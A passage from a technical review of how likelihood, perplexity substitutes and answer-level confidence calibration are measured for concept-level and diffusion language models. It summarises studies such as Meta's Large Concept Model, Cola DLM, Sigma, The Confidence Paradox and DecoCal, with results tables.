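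### Meta's Large Concept Model

Meta tried both approaches in its Large Concept Model, published in December 2024. The system splits text into sentences and turns each into a vector with SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder for 200 languages (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024, *Large Concept Models*). A transformer predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, and SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words. The researchers compared five versions with about 1.6 billion parameters each.

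One version uses plain regression. Two use diffusion. One-Tower handles the context and the denoising in a single transformer, while Two-Tower uses a separate transformer for each. The other two versions build the vector from 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error.

One of the quantized versions gives a probability to every codebook entry at each of the 64 steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the 64 chosen entries would give the exact probability of the quantized vector, which is one of about 10²⁵⁰ possible vectors. None of the five comes closer to reporting p(z). This would still not be the probability of a sentence, because many vectors can decode to the same words. Quantization also loses detail, and with SONAR's original decoder the quantized vectors reached only about 70% of the usual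 reconstruction score.

Barrault and colleagues evaluated all five versions with substitutes for perplexity. In each test, the model received real text and predicted the next sentence. These are the results on ROC-stories, a collection of five-sentence stories:

| Version | Distance | Round-trip distance | Contrastive accuracy | Paraphrasing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.177 | 0.237 | 72.4% | 1.85 | 0.06 |
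| Diffusion, One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 80.2% | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion, Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 80.6% | 2.09 | 1.14 |
| Quantized, predicts vectors | 0.236 | 0.237 | 76.0% | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| Quantized, predicts codes | 0.240 | 0.246 | 81.1% | 1.87 | 0.68 |

The distance from the predicted vector to the real one is clearly smaller for regression than for diffusion, as expected, since regression trains on almost the same quantity. A good sampler should have a larger distance. If a model samples from exactly the right distribution, its expected squared distance from the real vector is twice that of the distribution's mean, so its typical distance is about 1.41 times as large. On the four text collections in the study, the diffusion versions' distances were about 1.3 to 1.4 times those of regression. These figures are no reason to prefer regression, but they don't prove that the sampling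 was right, since bad predictions would also increase the distance.

Round-trip distance is measured after decoding the predicted vector into a sentence and encoding that sentence again. Regression loses its advantage on this measure, with its distance rising from 0.177 to 0.237. The increase suggests that its predictions lie away from the vectors of real sentences, as midpoints between them would. The distance would not rise this way if the predicted vector encoded a fluent but wrong sentence.

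Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the batch that are further from the prediction than the real next sentence is. Random predictions would score about 50%. Contrastive accuracy can get worse when distance improves. On C4, a collection of web text, one change to the training noise reduced the Two-Tower model's distance from 0.265 to 0.252 but also lowered its contrastive accuracy from 75.4% to 70.6%. Another change raised them to 0.307 and 80.3%. Contrastive accuracy also depends on which sentences are in the batch, and a model might score well just by staying on topic.

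The paraphrasing score measures copying. It is the prediction's highest similarity to any earlier sentence, divided by that of the real next sentence. All five versions scored well above 1, so their predictions were closer to earlier sentences than the human-written sentences were.

The mutual-information score measures coherence as the average increase in the log-probability per token that GPT-2 assigns to a generated sentence when it is also given the ten preceding sentences. Regression scored close to zero, and on C4 it scored −0.105, meaning that the context made its sentences slightly less probable. The measure's weakness is that repeating an earlier sentence also raises the score. Strengthening guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the context, raised mutual information but also increased paraphrasing and the distance from the real sentence.

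A separate coherence measure gives the mutual information score some support, because it ranks the three approaches in the same order. After further training on stories, regression scored 0.48 on coherence, the quantized versions 0.70 and 0.85, and the diffusion versions 0.94 and 0.97.

These measures score a model's predictions but not its confidence in them. There appears to be no published calibration test of a concept-level model. A researcher could test calibration by sampling many vectors for each question, decoding them, grouping the answers by meaning, and comparing the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group's answer is correct. This would work for the diffusion and quantized versions but not for the regression version, which always predicts the same vector for a given question.

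### Fragile sentences

Even a nearly perfect vector can decode to the wrong words. Barrault and colleagues call a sentence fragile if a small change to its vector causes a large change in the decoded text. To measure this, they encode the sentence, mix its vector with random noise, decode the result and compare it with the original, either by overlap in wording or by similarity under an unrelated encoder. The fragility score is the negative of the average similarity over many noise levels.

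In a study of 50 million text fragments, longer sentences were generally more fragile, and the researchers warn against sentences of more than 250 characters. The most fragile 5% were typically hyperlinks, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that switches between languages. A small decoding error in exact details like these can turn a correct answer into a false one.

Fragility depends on the decoder. A version of SONAR's decoder trained on noisy vectors was much more tolerant of noise. Fragility doesn't depend on the question or on the model's confidence in its answer. High fragility could be a sign that a correct idea may be garbled in decoding, but a sentence with low fragility can still be false.

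### Getting token probabilities back

SONAR-LLM also predicts a sentence vector but learns from the words it produces. In Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, training works as follows:

1. A transformer reads the vectors of the earlier sentences and predicts one vector for the next.
2. SONAR's decoder receives this vector and gives a probability to each token of the real next sentence, given the real tokens before it.
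3. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the transformer to reduce this loss and leaves the decoder frozen.

The transformer always predicts the same vector for the same context, so the product of the decoder's token probabilities is the exact probability of the sentence under the model, with no need to integrate over vectors. But that one vector must represent every possible continuation. After "Mia opened the box", the transformer must predict a vector from which the decoder will produce the kitten half the time and the empty box the other half. A vector that does this well may not exist, because SONAR's decoder learned to recover one particular sentence (or its translation) from each vector.

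Dragunov and colleagues trained this model, an ordinary token model and two of Meta's designs on simple children's stories. For each design, they fitted the validation loss as L = aN^(−α) + b, where N is the number of trainable parameters and b is the limit that the loss approaches as N grows. They also had GPT-4o grade 512 stories generated by the largest models.

| Model | What the loss measures | Fitted floor | Grammar (out of 10) | Coherence (out of 10) |
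|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | Cross-entropy | 1.04 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| SONAR-LLM | Cross-entropy through SONAR's decoder | 1.70 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Concept model, diffusion | Squared distance, averaged over noise levels | 84.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Concept model, regression | Squared distance | 199 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The floors happen to rank the models in the same order as the grades, but a floor of 199 isn't 117 times worse than one of 1.70. Multiplying every sentence vector by 10 would raise the last two floors to 8,410 and 19,900 without changing the output. The floors of 84.1 and 199 can't be compared with each other either, because the diffusion loss includes easy cases in which the vector has very little noise. The first two floors are both cross-entropies, but they can be compared directly only if both models split text into the same tokens. If they do, and the losses are averages per token,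 the floors correspond to perplexities of 2.8 and 5.5.

The GPT-4o grades are better evidence here, and they are consistent with the argument about midpoints. The regression model's stories received by far the lowest grades, and SONAR-LLM's grades were closest to the token model's.

However, better likelihood did not always bring better text. Training the decoder along with the rest of a larger model cut cross-entropy by more than 10% but didn't significantly improve the quality of the model's summaries. It did help where exact wording matters. Accuracy on a test of finding numbers in long documents rose from 21.6% to 41%, which fits the finding that numbers are fragile.

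A model can also use concepts and still predict the next token. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, in which each predicted concept covers four tokens. The model adds the concept vector to its internal representation of the text, then predicts the next token. Because earlier tokens fully determine the concept, ordinary perplexity still applies. At 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM's perplexity on web text was 14.40, compared with 14.99 for a standard model and 14.94 for one with extra layers to match its size. Its concept predictions are also trained on squared error, so they too may be averages of several possibilities, but the model can still choose between those possibilities when it predicts the tokens.

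### Two estimates for latent diffusion

Cola DLM, the subject of *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, keeps the integral and estimates it. An encoder maps text to vectors, a diffusion-style model called the prior learns how those vectors are distributed, and a decoder turns vectors back into text. To score a text x, the procedure draws K vectors from q(z | x), the encoder's distribution for that text. Each vector gets a weight:

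w = p(x | z) · p(z) / q(z | x)

The average of the importance weight w over the encoder's distribution is exactly p(x). The average of log w is the ELBO, which is a lower bound on log p(x) by the same inequality as for masked diffusion. The logarithm of the average of K sampled weights is the importance-weighted estimate, which is still too low on average but approaches log p(x) as K grows.

Suppose that w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so the true probability is 0.3. The ELBO corresponds to a probability of 0.224, and the importance-weighted estimate with two samples corresponds to 0.259 on average. If the text is a single token, the ELBO gives an upper bound of 4.47 on its perplexity, and the two-sample estimate gives 3.86. The true perplexity is 3.33.

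Computing p(z) is also difficult. The prior turns random noise into latent vectors through a smooth flow, so the procedure computes p(z) by running the flow backwards and tracking how much it stretches or compresses the space. When there are many dimensions, it estimates this change using random directions. The random errors in log w average out in the ELBO, but they inflate the average of w, so a noisy importance-weighted estimate may no longer be a lower bound.

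The published examples show how poorly these perplexities can reflect the quality of the text. In one, the story has reached "Mira stood" and the real next word is "at". The researchers compared four versions of the latent space with different signal-to-noise ratios. A higher ratio means that the encoder concentrates its vectors more narrowly.

| Encoder's log signal-to-noise ratio | Estimated perplexity of "at" | Word or mark the model generated |
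|---|---|---|
| Learned, about 4.5 | 1,150,000 | on |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 59,900,000 | behind |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 245 | , |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 642 | in |

In the first row, the decoder gives "at" a probability of 0.9996 when it receives the encoder's vector. The log density of that vector is 18.70 under the encoder but 4.74 under the prior. The difference of about 13.96 accounts for almost the whole perplexity, since e^13.96 is about 1.15 million. The decoder's probability therefore gives almost no information about how well the model predicted the word.

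The model probably doesn't assign "at" such a low probability. A uniform guess among 100,000 tokens would give it a perplexity of 100,000, and the score used for generative perplexity gives it 6.9. The integral counts every vector that decodes to "at", but both estimates sample only where the encoder puts the word. If the prior puts its vectors slightly to one side of that region, the decoder can still produce "at", but the estimate assigns it almost no probability. More samples would eventually correct this, but the number needed may be impractical if the encoder's distribution is very narrow. For a single token, it might be better to sample vectors from the prior and average the decoder's probabilities, but hardly any of those vectors would decode to a given long text.

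These examples come from three words in one passage, so they prove little by themselves, but the benchmark results are consistent with them. The learned setting had the best average score over three tasks, 22.1, although its estimated perplexity was above 780,000 for all three words. Fixing the ratio at 1.0 gave much lower perplexities but also a lower average score, 18.8. The researchers therefore tested Cola DLM on multiple-choice questions by having it write an answer instead of ranking the options by likelihood.

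### Ranking answers with a continuous model

Likelihood ranking works much better for Sigma, a continuous diffusion model from NVIDIA with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Sigma gives every token its own vector of 16 numbers and denoises blocks of 32 tokens (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*). Unlike many continuous models, it outputs probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, and its training objective includes the bound on the likelihood.

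The bound has three parts. The first measures how much information about the text remains at the highest noise level. The second is the cross-entropy of reading the tokens from almost clean vectors. The third is the squared error of the predicted vectors, weighted and integrated over all noise levels. To score an answer, the researchers used 8 samples for the second part and 128 noise levels for the third.

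Sigma can also run as an autoregressive (AR) model, so the two modes can be compared within the same network. The figures below are accuracies for the 8B version without the extra token-vector regularization used in the main models.

| Benchmark | AR likelihood | Diffusion bound |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.58% | 73.96% |
| WinoGrande | 76.48% | 75.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 82.28% | 80.85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.67% | 58.19% |
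| PIQA | 80.41% | 76.44% |
| HellaSwag | 75.70% | 69.03% |
| Average | 75.02% | 72.28% |

For the 3B version, the averages were 70.03% and 68.40%. The bound is therefore good enough to rank most answers correctly. It does best on MMLU, where each option is a single token, and worst on HellaSwag, where longer options leave more room for error in the estimate. The looseness of the bound probably explains only part of the drop, because the two modes have separate output layers and learn different distributions. Yang and colleagues also tested a masked diffusion model of the same size, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, and found a similar drop, from 74.78% to 73.02%.

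These tests measure only accuracy, not whether Sigma's scores would make calibrated probabilities. As with masked diffusion, the bound doesn't account for the sampler's settings, which here are the guidance, the sharpening and the number of steps. Regularizing the token vectors barely changed Sigma's perplexity, but with only eight steps per block, it raised the 3B model's average on six mathematics and coding benchmarks from 37.1% to 50.8%.

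## Is a diffusion model's token confidence calibrated?

Masked diffusion models output token probabilities directly, so the simplest confidence score for an answer is the average probability of its tokens. On mathematics problems this average is usually far too high, but it can still rank right answers above wrong ones. The results depend on when researchers record the probabilities, because a token's probability changes as the model fills in the rest of the text.

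### One token, three probabilities

In the earlier two-token example, the prompt is "The film is set in" and the model fills two masks with "Los Angeles". If it fills the second position first, "Los" has three probabilities (0.99 is another invented number):

| When the network predicts "Los" | What it sees after the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything is revealed | Two masks | 0.5 |
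| At commitment | A mask and "Angeles" | 0.9 |
| From the finished text | "Los" and "Angeles" | 0.99 |

The probability from the finished text is an odd quantity, because "Los" is part of the input. Masked diffusion training scores only the predictions at masked positions, so it doesn't determine what the network should output at visible positions. In practice, the output tends to be high for any token that fits the surrounding text, even if it is wrong. If the right answer is "Los Angeles" but the model has written "San Diego", "San" still fits with "Diego". Likewise, once a solution contains a wrong intermediate result, a final answer that follows from it fits better than the right answer.

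Commitment probabilities have a milder form of this problem, since tokens filled late depend on tokens filled early. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran point out in *Unsure but Certain* (2026) that these probabilities are also biased upwards, because the sampler chooses the positions where confidence is highest. *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the usual confidence measures, top probability and probability margin, also ignore how tokens depend on each other.

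### Predictable tokens and right answers

A model's token predictions are calibrated if, among tokens it predicts with probability 0.8, about 80% match the real text. Samplers rely on this when they keep confident predictions and remask the rest. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends checking calibration separately at different steps and masking rates, because a model might be overconfident early in generation and underconfident near the end. The survey treats uncertainty about a whole sequence as a separate, open problem.

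Even perfect token calibration would not give the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, each with a well-calibrated probability of 0.95. The average, 0.95, describes how predictable a typical token is, while the product, about 0.00004, is closer to the probability of this exact wording. The probability that the final number is correct could be almost anything. Most tokens are routine words, and lowering the probability of one crucial digit from 0.95 to 0.05 changes the average by less than half a percentage point.

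### The Confidence Paradox

Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) ran the most detailed test of answer-level calibration in *The Confidence Paradox*. They compared LLaDA-8B with two AR models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. LLaDA generated each answer in 128 steps, always choosing the most likely tokens. The researchers then fed the finished text back into the network and averaged the probabilities it gave the output tokens at their own positions. For the AR models, they averaged the ordinary next-token probabilities.

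The benchmarks include two sets of school word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a version of GSM8K with harder numbers (GSM-Hard), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Benchmark | LLaDA accuracy | LLaDA ECE | Qwen ECE | LLaDA AUROC | Qwen AUROC | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 31.2% | 11.7% | 0.826 | 0.611 | 0.737 |
| SVAMP | 86.2% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
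| MATH-500 | 15.6% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 0.836 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| GSM-Hard | 24.8% | 68.2% | 41.9% | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| TriviaQA | 43.4% | 56.0% | 30.3% | 0.533 | 0.850 | 0.839 |

The difference between calibration and ranking is clearest on GSM8K, where LLaDA has nearly three times Qwen's calibration error but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers a confidence of 0.98 and 40 wrong answers a confidence of 0.92. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the mean confidence is 0.956 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE with a single bin is 0.356. With the 15 bins that Li and colleagues generally used, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.38. A user who knew to reject answers with confidence below 0.95 could still catch every error.

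LLaDA's advantage in ranking its answers is less general than the comparison with Qwen suggests. Llama's AUROC on GSM8K is 0.737, so LLaDA's lead over Llama is less than half its lead over Qwen. Llama ranks its answers better than LLaDA does on SVAMP and about equally well on GSM-Hard. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's confidence is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while both autoregressive models do well. LLaDA's large advantage on MATH-500 is based on fewer than 80 right answers.

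LLaDA's higher ECE on GSM8K also seems to be due mostly to its lower accuracy, which accounts for about 17 points of the 19.5-point difference from Qwen. Its higher confidence accounts for fewer than 3. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Both models seem to be overconfident throughout on GSM8K, since regrouping the answers did not change either model's ECE. If so, their mean confidences are about 94% for LLaDA and 91.5% for Qwen.

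LLaDA's mean confidence did not fall as math problems got harder. Li and colleagues grouped GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic operations in the reference solution. From the easiest group to the hardest, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 52.0% and its ECE rose from 21.8% to 41.7%, which implies a mean confidence of about 94% in both groups. Within each group, confidence still correlated with correctness.

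Overconfidence of this kind also occurs outside diffusion models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial language models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, is also overconfident when it sorts texts into categories instead of generating answers. Its raw scores on this task typically have an ECE of 0.4 to 0.7, according to *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026).

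### Does the confidence measure consistency?

Li and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model's confidence score measures whether a solution is internally consistent. An arithmetic mistake usually contradicts other numbers in the solution, whereas a false fact can fit its sentence. This would explain why the score works on mathematics but fails on trivia.

One test changed a single item in a correct statement and compared the probabilities LLaDA gave the original and the replacement. Over 500 pairs for each kind of error, the average probability was 98.7% for correct sums and 73.1% for wrong ones. For trivia answers, the averages were 88.8% and 86.6%. The probability therefore fell much more for false arithmetic than for false facts.

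However, Qwen reacted more strongly than LLaDA to both kinds of error. Its averages were 97.8% and 57.3% for sums, and 31.3% and 13.5% for trivia. Sensitivity to arithmetic therefore can't explain why LLaDA ranked whole solutions better than Qwen. The scoring method may explain more of the difference. LLaDA's score comes from an extra pass over the finished solution, while Qwen computes each probability before the rest of the solution exists. When the researchers instead averaged the probabilities recorded at all steps of LLaDA's generation, its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.826 to 0.724. The best version they tried, an average over the last quarter of the steps, reached 0.761, only slightly above Llama's 0.737.

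### Rescaling the confidence

Good ranking means that a simple adjustment might fix the calibration. Temperature scaling, the standard one, converts a confidence c to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), divides by a constant T, and converts back. T comes from a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Larger values pull all confidences towards 50%, but they never change the ranking. (Here the temperature acts on a finished score, so it has no effect on generation.)

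Li and colleagues fitted the temperature T on 30% of the GSM8K questions and tested it on the rest. LLaDA's ECE fell from 31.0% to 12.1%, and its AUROC stayed at 0.826. Their own method, difficulty-aware temperature scaling, sorts answers into five groups by raw confidence and fits a temperature to each group. It lowered LLaDA's ECE to 10.1%. The two methods lowered Qwen's ECE from 11.7% to 2.3% and 1.6% respectively, so LLaDA was about as badly calibrated after rescaling as Qwen was before it.

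Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. On MATH-500, LLaDA is right about 16% of the time and nearly always more than 50% confident, so the ECE after scaling must be at least about 34%. Scaling reduced the measured ECE from 73.7% to 42.5%. A calibration method that can move confidences across 50% would suit such tasks better. Li and colleagues tried two such methods on GSM8K, histogram binning and isotonic regression. Both brought the ECE to nearly zero, although flexible methods like these can do so almost automatically on the data used to fit them.

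The improvement looks less impressive when measured by Brier score. On GSM8K, scaling improved LLaDA's score from 0.299 to 0.212. Giving every answer the same confidence of 62.9% would score 0.233, so the raw confidences were worse than this uninformative forecast and the scaled ones were modestly better. Qwen's scaled confidences scored 0.158, barely better than the 0.161 it would get from a constant confidence.

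The adjustment also depends on the questions. A temperature fitted on the easier GSM8K problems reduced LLaDA's ECE on the harder ones from 37.4% to 17.5%. For Qwen, a temperature fitted on hard problems raised the ECE on easy ones from 5.5% to 12.2%.

### Typing errors

Yadav and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with 400 problems, in clean form and with some characters swapped. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the commitment probabilities. With swapped characters, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its mean confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. They attribute this to the model turning a garbled question into a coherent but different one and then solving it consistently.

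| Model | AUROC, clean prompts | AUROC, swapped characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream 7B | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.624 | 0.612 |

LLaDA's ranking was much weaker here than in *The Confidence Paradox* even on clean prompts, and Llama's was better. Yadav and colleagues attribute LLaDA's lower figure to a different scoring formula and probably a smaller generation budget. Their figures don't really support their conclusion that diffusion confidence loses more of its ranking ability when prompts contain errors. Llama lost the most, and the average gap between the two families was about the same with errors (0.063) as without (0.068).

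Temperature scaling behaved as expected from the 50% limit. On clean prompts, where LLaDA was right more than half the time, it reduced the ECE from 0.410 to 0.015. With swapped characters, LLaDA was right 37% of the time, so temperature scaling could not bring the ECE below about 0.13. It reduced the ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 by flattening practically all confidences to about 50%.

A detector trained to recognize corrupted prompts had an ECE of only 0.012 on the same questions, but its AUROC was 0.533. It had learned to identify questions that contained errors, and this hardly helped it tell right answers from wrong ones.

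### Scoring an answer by regenerating it

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, turned the probability from the finished text into a general-purpose score called DiSE. The network reads the prompt and answer without any masks, and the score is

DiSE = average over selected positions i of log p(xᵢ | whole text, including xᵢ)

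A network that copied its input would give every token a probability near 1, which would make the score useless. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by replacing one token of a text with a random one and looking at what the network predicted at that position. The original token was among the five most likely in 89% of 20,000 trials. The network evidently relies on the surrounding text even at visible positions, although its training never required this.

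The score needs only one network pass, but it isn't the likelihood of the text. In the two-token example, a version of the score that hides each token in turn gives "Los" 0.9 and "Angeles" 0.8. Their product is 0.72, although the model generates the phrase with a probability between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the sampler. If "New York" also had conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the two products would add up to 1.44, which is impossible for the probabilities of competing texts. The products are too high because each token is predicted given the other, and no factor accounts for the probability of choosing that pair in the first place. DiSE goes further and includes the token being predicted in the network's input.

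Zhong and colleagues nevertheless used DiSE in place of likelihood on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. With LLaDA, picking the option with the highest score gave these accuracies:

| Scoring method | Network passes per score | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO, 1 sample | 1 | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| ELBO, 32 samples | 32 | 47.8% | 28.6% |
| DiSE | 1 | 54.2% | 30.1% |

The positions scored in this test make it clearer that DiSE is a different quantity. For ARC-Challenge, the score covers only the last two tokens of the prompt and none of the answer, so it measures how predictable the end of the question becomes when a particular answer follows it. For GPQA, it covers seven prompt tokens and the first two tokens of the answer. This may be a good way to pick an option, but a user would need to know which positions to choose for each benchmark. The 1.5-point difference on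 GPQA could easily be chance, since the benchmark has 448 questions.

The researchers then tested whether DiSE identifies correct solutions. LLaDA generated five answers per question on three mathematics benchmarks and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, at three output lengths. DiSE, using the last ten tokens of the answer, had an average AUROC of 0.637, against 0.573 for the 32-sample ELBO. Choosing the highest-scoring of the five answers raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 57.4%. With LLaDA 1.5, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.592 for DiSE and 0.567 for the ELBO.

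An AUROC of 0.637 is far below the 0.826 in *The Confidence Paradox*, even though the two confidence scores are closely related. Scoring only the last ten tokens does not explain the gap, because scoring all tokens gave no more than 0.60 on GSM8K. One likely cause is that Zhong and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Across different questions, AUROC can also be higher because the score separates questions the model handles well from those it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues did not test calibration, and an average log-probability would need rescaling before it could be read as the probability that an answer is right.

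The paper's third use of DiSE is to control answer length. The method generates an answer of fixed length, masks its last 20 tokens, adds one more mask, and regenerates the ending. It keeps the longer version if the score improves, and stops after four consecutive failures or ten rounds. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 53.8% for LLaDA and from 53.4% to 54.9% for LLaDA 1.5, with about 44% more network passes. Allowing ten more tokens from the start brought almost no gain. Some of the improvement may come from having several tries at the ending rather than from the added length.

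### Averaging before committing

The sampler also uses confidence to choose which tokens to keep, so miscalibration can cause errors as well as hide them. *DecoCal* (Xu, Zhang and Wan, 2026) describes a case in which LLaDA 1.5 had to add up hours of work. The model committed the digits "9" and "6" at steps 42 and 43 of 89, before it had worked out the solution. The finished text gave the sum as 20 + 28 + 56 = 96, but the correct total is 104.

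DecoCal tries to prevent this by keeping a running average of the predictions at every position. If q is the average so far and p is the new prediction, the update is

new q ∝ q^(1 − w) · p^w, with w = σ(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and KL is the divergence between the two distributions. The sampler commits a token only if its averaged probability is at least 0.9 and it is the most likely token in the current prediction. If no token qualifies, the sampler commits the one with the highest current probability. If a committed token's current probability later drops below its averaged probability, the sampler masks it again, at most once per position. With DecoCal, the model filled in the total only at step 203 of 218, after most of the reasoning, and got 104.

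The weight w on the new prediction is at least 0.5 and grows with the size of the change. If the average gives "96" a probability of 0.9 and "104" 0.1, and the new prediction gives them 0.2 and 0.8, then w is about 0.94 and the average for "104" rises to 0.76 in one step. The method therefore smooths small fluctuations more than sudden reversals. Adapting the weight seems to matter little, since fixing it at 0.5 reduced accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.0% to 61.8%, while removing the averaging reduced it to 57.5%.

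DecoCal raised LLaDA 1.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.0% to 63.0% and reduced the number of steps from 256 to 174. It raised Dream's accuracy from 36.0% to 60.1%, but that starting point was unusually low. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) reports 76.2% for Dream on the same benchmark with an ordinary confidence threshold, though in a different setup.

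Xu and colleagues measured calibration on 200 GSM8K problems, combining the commitment probabilities of each answer in four ways:

| Confidence of the answer | ECE, ordinary sampler | ECE, DecoCal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mean token probability | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| Highest token probability | 0.340 | 0.305 |
| Last token's probability | 0.382 | 0.216 |

DecoCal did better on three of the four measures, but the ordinary sampler had the best figure in the table. The choice of formula makes as much difference as the choice of sampler. If about 60% of the answers were right, overconfidence alone could produce at most about 0.4, so many right answers must have had a low mean probability to produce the ordinary sampler's 0.548. This is the opposite of the pattern in *The Confidence Paradox*.

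### Averaging over networks

Jiang and Park's own method, BAYESER, averages over slightly different versions of the network instead of over steps. It randomly changes the weights of a few layers, keeping the changes small where the predictions are most sensitive to them, and averages the resulting token probabilities. The sampler then fills the positions whose averaged distributions have the lowest entropy. A prediction keeps its high confidence only if it holds up under these small changes to the network.

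With Dream, this reduced the ECE on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, from 0.292 to 0.163, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The Brier score improved from 0.319 to 0.256, which is still slightly worse than giving every answer the same confidence (0.245). On GSM8K the ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.065, but ordering positions by a single network's entropy already gave 0.071. On MATH-500 it fell only from 0.455 to 0.427. Evaluation on another set of programming tasks took between 1.3 and 4 times as long, depending on the settings.

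On GSM8K with ordinary sampling, the tokens of the final answer were worse calibrated than the solution as a whole, with an ECE of 0.179 against 0.100. This fits the problem with late tokens, because by the time the model fills in the final number, the reasoning before it may leave only one plausible choice. The model's confidence in that number then doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

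### Training and remasking

A diffusion model may be overconfident partly because it learns to treat visible tokens as reliable. Every visible token in training comes from a real text, but during generation the visible tokens include the model's own mistakes.

*Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion* (Asada and Miwa, 2026) trains the model on its own output to correct this. The model fills in a masked text, the procedure masks part of the result again, and the model has to recover the original text despite any errors that remain visible. Two or three rounds of this worked best. The sampler then scores each token by its uncertainty plus a bonus for positions it has rarely remasked, and remasks the tokens with the highest scores. The bonus makes the sampler recheck tokens that look certain.

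The new training alone raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 46.9% to 52.8%, the new sampler alone raised it to 53.6%, and the two together raised it to 57.3%. On news summaries, the new training alone lowered the score for factual accuracy from 27.2 to 25.7, while the new sampler alone raised it to 43.6. Asada and Miwa say the training produces better-calibrated uncertainty, but their main experiments measure only the quality of the text.

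*MDPO* (2025) addresses the same mismatch and proposes a remasking rule based on the highest confidence each position has reached so far. Unlike LLaDA's rule, it can remask tokens from earlier steps. But this maximum never falls, so a single overconfident prediction can keep a wrong token from being remasked for the rest of the generation.

Better remasking rules may not help much without new training. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested three rules that require no new training. At the standard block length of 32 tokens, they did no better than never remasking, and they helped only with blocks of 128. The paper suggests that models trained only to fill in masks learn a strong tendency to leave visible tokens unchanged, which a new sampling rule can't easily override. DecoCal's gains may also be smaller at the standard length, because its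 tests on LLaDA 1.5 treated the whole output, usually 256 tokens, as one block.

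## Which signals flag wrong answers without training a detector?

Choosing which answers to check requires a good ranking of how likely each is to be wrong, but the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. For diffusion models, this ranking can use token confidence as well as the number of steps an answer took, the predictions the sampler rejected and the earlier drafts. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the broadest test of these signals and compared them with methods designed for AR models. None of the methods in this section is trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

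The study covers LLaDA 1.5, Dream, the random-token model DiffusionGemma and ReFusion, another masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Four of its eight datasets test multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA), questions within a conversation (CoQA) and mathematics (GSM8K). The other four test summaries of news articles (XSum) and chats (SamSum), and translations into English from French (WMT14) and German (WMT19). The main measure is PRR, calculated only up to the point where half of the answers are discarded, because few users would discard more. The study uses automatic scores instead of human judgments for the summaries, the translations and some of the answers.

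### Methods made for AR models

Some methods, such as perplexity, use only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy of the totals. Kernel language entropy (KLE) also samples several answers but ignores their probabilities and measures how much their meanings vary. CoCoA multiplies a token-based score, which in the version below is the average entropy of the token distributions, by the average dissimilarity between the main answer and the samples.

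| Mean PRR over eight datasets | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| KLE | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

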